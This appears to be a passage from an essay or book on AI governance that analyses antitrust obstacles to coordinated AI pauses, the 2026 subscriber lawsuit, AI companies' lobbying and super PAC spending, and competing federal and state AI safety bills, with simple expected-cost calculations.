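Felstead examines a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for pausing AI development. If a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer pauses and notifies the others, who then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but the plan will probably have little effect. A binding agreement carries more legal risk, and having each company sign a separate contract with a shared auditor falls somewhere in between. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

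An appeal to safety might not help. American engineers once defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make engineering dangerous, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because most of the people at risk are not customers. But a developer's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

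On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them on behalf of other subscribers. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down, when Amodei published his essay and the heads of the other three publicly supported it. The subscribers say a slowdown would give them less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

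The steel example shows why agreements between competitors are legally suspect. Suppose the steelmakers agreed to cut output from 80 units to the efficient 60 and charge 40. Total welfare would rise by 200, as it would under Pigou's tax, but the owners would keep the 1,200 that the tax would have raised for the public. They would also be tempted to cut output to the monopolist's 40 units, which would return total welfare to its level before the agreement. If they agreed only to install the filter that costs 4 a unit, they would still compete on price and gain nothing at their customers' expense. AI developers therefore have a stronger case for agreeing on safeguards than for agreeing on how much to build.

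Amodei asked the American government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies don't need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin the work. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Felstead takes a middle position. He does not want a general exemption for AI companies, but thinks officials should say when courts ought to weigh a safety agreement's merits.

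He considers a statute the cleanest solution, because a company that stops because the law requires it to has not conspired with anyone. It would also bind developers that would never have signed an agreement, and leave the decision about how much to slow down to people who do not profit from it.

### What staying in the race requires

Competition law therefore gives developers a partial excuse. A company that would stop if its rivals did may not be free to agree with them to stop. But it is still free to slow down alone and to ask for a law, as even the subscribers who are suing accept. Like the steelmaker who pollutes only because his rival does, a developer that cites the race should support a binding rule that would end it. Anthropic's statement that it "expects" it would pause is a useful start but not a commitment.

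A developer that says it needs a lead should also be willing to use that lead to make its systems safer. Askell and colleagues note that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed when the next company is far behind. If a developer is three months ahead and uses none of that time for testing or security, its lead has sped up the race without making anything safer. The developer should also publish safety research that its rivals can use, since its argument for staying in the race depends on making their systems safer too.

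Outside evaluators can check the developer's safeguards, but they cannot check how much the developer speeds up its rivals. Someone independent has to estimate that too, and a developer that defends itself by pointing to the race should help them do it.

Finally, a developer that stays in the race should say what would make it leave. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But the argument for staying also requires a developer to leave if its presence adds more risk than it removes, even if safe AI is possible. Carlsmith thinks this may become true of Anthropic, and wishes he were more confident that the company would then drop out. He is also wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on it doing good things even when they would cripple its business. A developer could make its promise to leave more credible by publishing its conditions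 now, and by letting people who own none of its shares decide whether those conditions have been met.

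## How should AI companies' attempts to shape regulation be judged?

A developer that says it cannot slow down alone should want a law that slows its rivals too. American legislators have proposed laws on frontier AI since 2024, and AI companies have supported some, weakened others and fought a few. As with a steelmaker's lobbying, we should ask whether the law addresses a real market failure, whether it is worth its cost, whether the company's claims are honest and, if the company objects, whether it offers a workable alternative. We also have to distinguish companies from their executives and investors, who paid for much of the campaigning themselves.

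### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow written safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have exposed them to lawsuits if they took too little care and a catastrophe followed. OpenAI opposed the bill in an August 2024 letter to its author, Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

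Anthropic wrote to Wiener in July that it would support the bill only if he amended it. One of its main requests was to limit the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm occurred. Wiener made several of the changes, and Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

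In its letter, OpenAI objected to the bill's remedy but did not dispute the danger. Its alternative, action by Congress, was weak because no comparable bill was close to passing there. Anthropic engaged with the bill's details. Its request was reasonable for ordinary harms, since nobody knew exactly which precautions to require, but it weakened the bill for catastrophes, where the stakes were highest. A developer that could pay only 2% of the damage from a catastrophe has little to fear from a lawsuit afterwards, so the state needs to be able to act before the harm occurs.

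The next two laws required less. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before the final vote. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that met federal or European standards as complying with California's. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticised an early version as too broad and a risk to smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version closer to California's law that December, which Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed.

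Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains that companies like his began with transparency laws because most policymakers saw AI as a mundane technology and nobody knew what form its dangers would take. He writes that these laws were not enough but felt like all that was possible. That fairly describes the mood in most of the country. In California, though, the legislature had passed a stronger bill, which the governor vetoed. Anthropic had given that bill only lukewarm support.

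### Who paid for the 2026 campaign?

By 2026 much of the fight over AI regulation had moved to elections. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks of super PACs. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards.

Leading the Future's biggest donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes its backers as OpenAI's president and investors in OpenAI. On the other side, Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections.

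The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Sledge counted $21.3 million in Federal Election Commission records that the two networks spent for and against him, more than two fifths of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Stan gives slightly higher figures, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him. By that count, the side that favoured regulation spent nearly twice as much, but Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

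Estimates of the AI industry's total political spending vary because they measure different things. A tracker run by the writer Molly White found that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) puts the crypto and AI industries' combined spending at $250 million, $170 million of it from crypto, which leaves a similar amount for AI. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a much larger figure, over $180 million, but it counts donations to super PACs and to nonprofits that do not name their donors, and some of that money was still unspent after the election. The figure also combines donations from companies, executives and investors, so it doesn't show how much any one of them gave.

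Both networks did poorly in the November elections. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Most of the Republicans that either network backed in the closest races also lost. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

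Altman's remark was about whether the spending worked, not whether it was right. A network can also influence legislators without winning many races. According to Sledge, AI donors copied a model from the crypto industry, in which a super PAC builds a huge fund, punishes candidates who want unwelcome rules and rewards allies in both parties. White thinks much of the crypto super PACs' influence in Congress comes from fear of them. A legislator who drops a bill because he fears an expensive primary, or supports a bill because he fears Public First, has learned nothing about whether the bill is any good.

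Brockman can reply that he spent his own money, so Friedman's complaint about managers who spend other people's money does not apply to him. But the people at risk can still object. If owners and executives may not use a company to protect a market failure, they may not use their own money to do it either. OpenAI is not responsible for its president's gift, but when it lobbies, it should tell legislators which of his aims it shares.

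The condition on Anthropic's gift shows some restraint, but less than it seems to. If a group had planned to spend $5 million of its general funds on policy education, a $5 million gift restricted to education would free that money for other work, including elections where the law allows it.

### Reasons for opposing the rules

According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the industry's main argument is that fifty sets of state rules would slow development and give China an advantage. Others worry about small developers or think it is too early to write detailed rules. Someone can accept that AI imposes an external cost and still doubt a particular remedy for any of these reasons.

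The complaint about conflicting state laws has some merit. Suppose each state's law costs a developer $20 million a year to follow, and the developer's systems impose the $20 billion a year of expected harm from the earlier example. If all fifty states passed such laws, replacing them with one federal law that cost as much to follow as a single state law would save $980 million a year. But if the federal law were weaker and left the expected harm more than 4.9% higher, the extra harm would outweigh the saving. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, names only three such state laws, in California, New York and Illinois. Replacing three laws would save $40 million a year, which a 0.2% increase in expected harm would cancel.

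The answer changes if the risk is very small. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the expected harm is $200 million a year, so having no rules would be better than having fifty state laws that cost $1 billion to follow. A donor who sincerely believes the risk is that small can therefore reasonably want Congress to override the states, but a developer that publicly acknowledges a much higher risk cannot use the same argument.

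Small developers have a fair complaint about fixed costs. If audits cost $6 million a year, they take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $60 million but only 0.06% of one that earns $10 billion. Legislators can deal with this by exempting small companies. SB 53's main duties apply only to large developers, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version of the federal FRONTIER Act as setting requirements according to a developer's size. But an exemption should not cover a small company with a very dangerous model, because the company's size doesn't make the people at risk any safer.

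The argument about China is strongest against rules that stop American developers for a long time and leave foreign ones free to continue, and much weaker against audits or incident reports. If American companies lead by six months, a rule that delays them by two weeks leaves them most of that lead. Congress could also apply the same rules to any foreign model that companies offer in the United States, much as it could put a charge on imported steel to match a domestic smoke tax. This would not protect Americans from a catastrophe that a foreign model caused elsewhere, so there is still a case for negotiating with other governments.

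The claim that rules are premature was more convincing in 2024. In a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other groups cited several whistleblowers' accounts and a summer of incidents involving multiple AI agents. They asked for binding, government-set standards and compulsory independent audits. Since nobody yet knows which standards are best, a regulator should be able to revise them, but this uncertainty doesn't justify having none.

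A company's motives for opposing a bill become clearer when lawmakers fix the problem it complained about. A company that objects only to following fifty different state rules should accept one federal rule as strict as California's, and a company worried about start-ups should accept a bill that exempts them. If it then objects for a new reason, it is probably protecting its profits, or it thinks the risk is small and should say so. Leading the Future asks for both a single national rulebook and light regulation. A single rulebook would be enough to resolve the complaint about conflicting state laws, so the group needs a separate argument for light regulation.

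### Companies that ask to be regulated

Anthropic has asked for regulation more often than its rivals, and critics suspect that it wants rules that would burden those rivals. It has a lot to gain. Karpf notes that it boasts of a $30 trillion market for its products. A company that already employs many safety researchers can also meet new safety requirements more cheaply than one that does not.

A rule can be good even if its supporter profits from it, as with DuPont and CFCs. But the suspicion would be justified if the requirement did little for safety, or if the company had shaped it to cover its rivals but not itself.

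On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published better evidence of Anthropic's aims, a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim argues that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Outside evaluators would have to assess developers for catastrophic risk, but the evaluators could certify themselves, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or to the evaluators.

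The court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking the model. The instruction was one-sided, though a sensible judge would hardly ignore that harm, since Commerce would still have to explain why the model was dangerous. The draft would also have overridden SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under existing law.

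Hashim did find that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act, including in its provisions on company security, on models that escape containment and on the automation of AI research. But the draft's main weaknesses would have helped every developer by limiting what governments could do to any of them, which does not fit the theory that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only if it passes a very strong federal standard. The draft kept state laws on child protection, whistleblowers and common-law liability, and it took its risk threshold from California law. He thought the power to halt a model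 needed a guard against abuse, but accepted that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever did. He also said Anthropic would revise the language on state laws, which *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports.

Mowshowitz replied that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. His argument is the stronger one where a mistake would be irreversible. If officials wrongly block a model for a month, people lose a month of its benefits and a court can then lift the order, whereas the damage from a model that a court wrongly leaves running may be impossible to undo. Cimino's worry about abuse is a good reason for a fast appeal, and perhaps for compensating the developer if the government acted without evidence.

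Cimino's best defence of overriding state laws is political. Some members of Congress do not want to pass any bill that fails to limit regulation, so a company that wants a law may have to offer them something. Suppose state laws reduce the risk by 5%. A strong federal bill would reduce it by 50% but has a one in five chance of passing, and a weaker bill that overrides the states would reduce it by 20% but has a three in five chance. If the state laws stay in force whenever a bill fails, the expected reduction is the same for both:

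- strong bill: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%;
- weaker bill: 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%.

A company could therefore honestly prefer the compromise. But Anthropic's draft had another fault. It did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so the rules could not change as models improved unless Congress passed another law. A company that expects AI to advance very fast has little excuse for proposing this.

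The companies are still divided over state bills, including a Massachusetts proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The proposal would cost each company money, so a company that supports it is at least asking for a rule that binds itself.

### Three bills and a change of terms

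Most of the earlier federal proposals in 2026 offered developers fewer state laws in return for new federal duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on the June draft that became the FRONTIER Act. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a Senate draft in September would have imposed a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws.

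By 4 December the terms of proposed AI regulation had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has become law.

| Bill | Who would test models | What sets it apart |
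|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

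The SAFE AI Act would do the most to make developers internalise the risk. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes the Act's rules as a floor that states may build on, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The emergency powers would start almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of the other measures would take 18 months. A developer that sincerely wants a faster or stronger law could criticise the bill for this delay, as long as the developer did not help to defeat it.

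OpenAI has the clearest record of supporting federal legislation this autumn, but it was supporting earlier texts. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) describes it as the company most supportive of the Senate Commerce Committee's talks in September. OpenAI also endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audits before the bill was revised (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). That endorsement does not carry over to the revised bill, because a company may have accepted the audits mainly to be rid of state laws. If OpenAI now supports the revised bill, its earlier support will look more public-spirited. If it turns against the bill over state laws alone, it should explain why it needs protection from state rules that Congress considers compatible with the federal ones.

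Anthropic has committed itself to principles rather than to any of the three bills. In November Amodei published proposed principles for AI legislation, which met a chilly reception outside the company, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). The comparison by Hashim and colleagues doesn't give any company's position on the bills, which is unsurprising because Schiff had announced the MONITOR Act only the day before, according to Targeted News Service. A company gives up very little by supporting regulation in general, and the harder question is which bill it will defend when members of Congress try to weaken it.

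### What the White House accord leaves undone

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies at the White House meeting, and says the administration was considering whether to make the framework binding. The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

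The accord could do some good before Congress acts. If all the leading companies actually hire auditors, none loses customers by being the only one to pay for audits. Each company also has a little more reason to trust the others, and the auditors gain experience that could be useful under a later law.

But the accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The accord cannot replace a regulator's power to block a model, penalties for breaking a rule, or a victim's right to compensation. It also does not cancel a company's duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, or bind developers that never signed it.

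A company therefore cannot use the accord as a reason to oppose a law. If it intends to keep its promises, a law with the same content adds little to its burden and stops its rivals from breaking theirs. Schiff (2026) makes a similar point in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He welcomed AI companies' calls for regulation, but wanted legislation requiring all of them to have independent monitors inside the company.

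### When the verdict depends on the risk

On every view in this dispute, it would be wrong for a company to give legislators false test results, or to hide a known danger while lobbying against a rule. Even Friedman's view prohibits deception. His view would, however, allow a company to campaign honestly for Congress to override state laws and put nothing in their place. On the other views, that campaign is wrong for any company that accepts that its systems pose a serious risk to outsiders.

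Other conduct is easy to defend. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is defensible because the law was cheap to follow and gave outsiders information they lacked. OpenAI did nothing wrong by asking California to recognise federal or European standards as equivalent, provided they really were. Companies may also point out a bill's faults in public and propose better wording. If the risk is serious, Public First's aims are easier to defend than Leading the Future's, though people who object to heavy election spending as such will object to both.

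The hardest cases depend on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's halves the risk of a $20 trillion catastrophe but delays useful products, at a cost to the public of $3 billion a year. If *p* is the yearly chance of catastrophe without it, licensing is worthwhile when

½ × *p* × $20 trillion > $3 billion, which means *p* > 0.03%.

An investor who puts the chance at 0.01% can in good faith oppose the licence because of its cost, but one who puts it at 0.1% cannot. Neither investor can prove their estimate, so anyone who lobbies for or against licensing should publish the estimate they are using. Legislators could then compare a developer's estimate with what the company writes in its safety reports and tells its investors about the same models.
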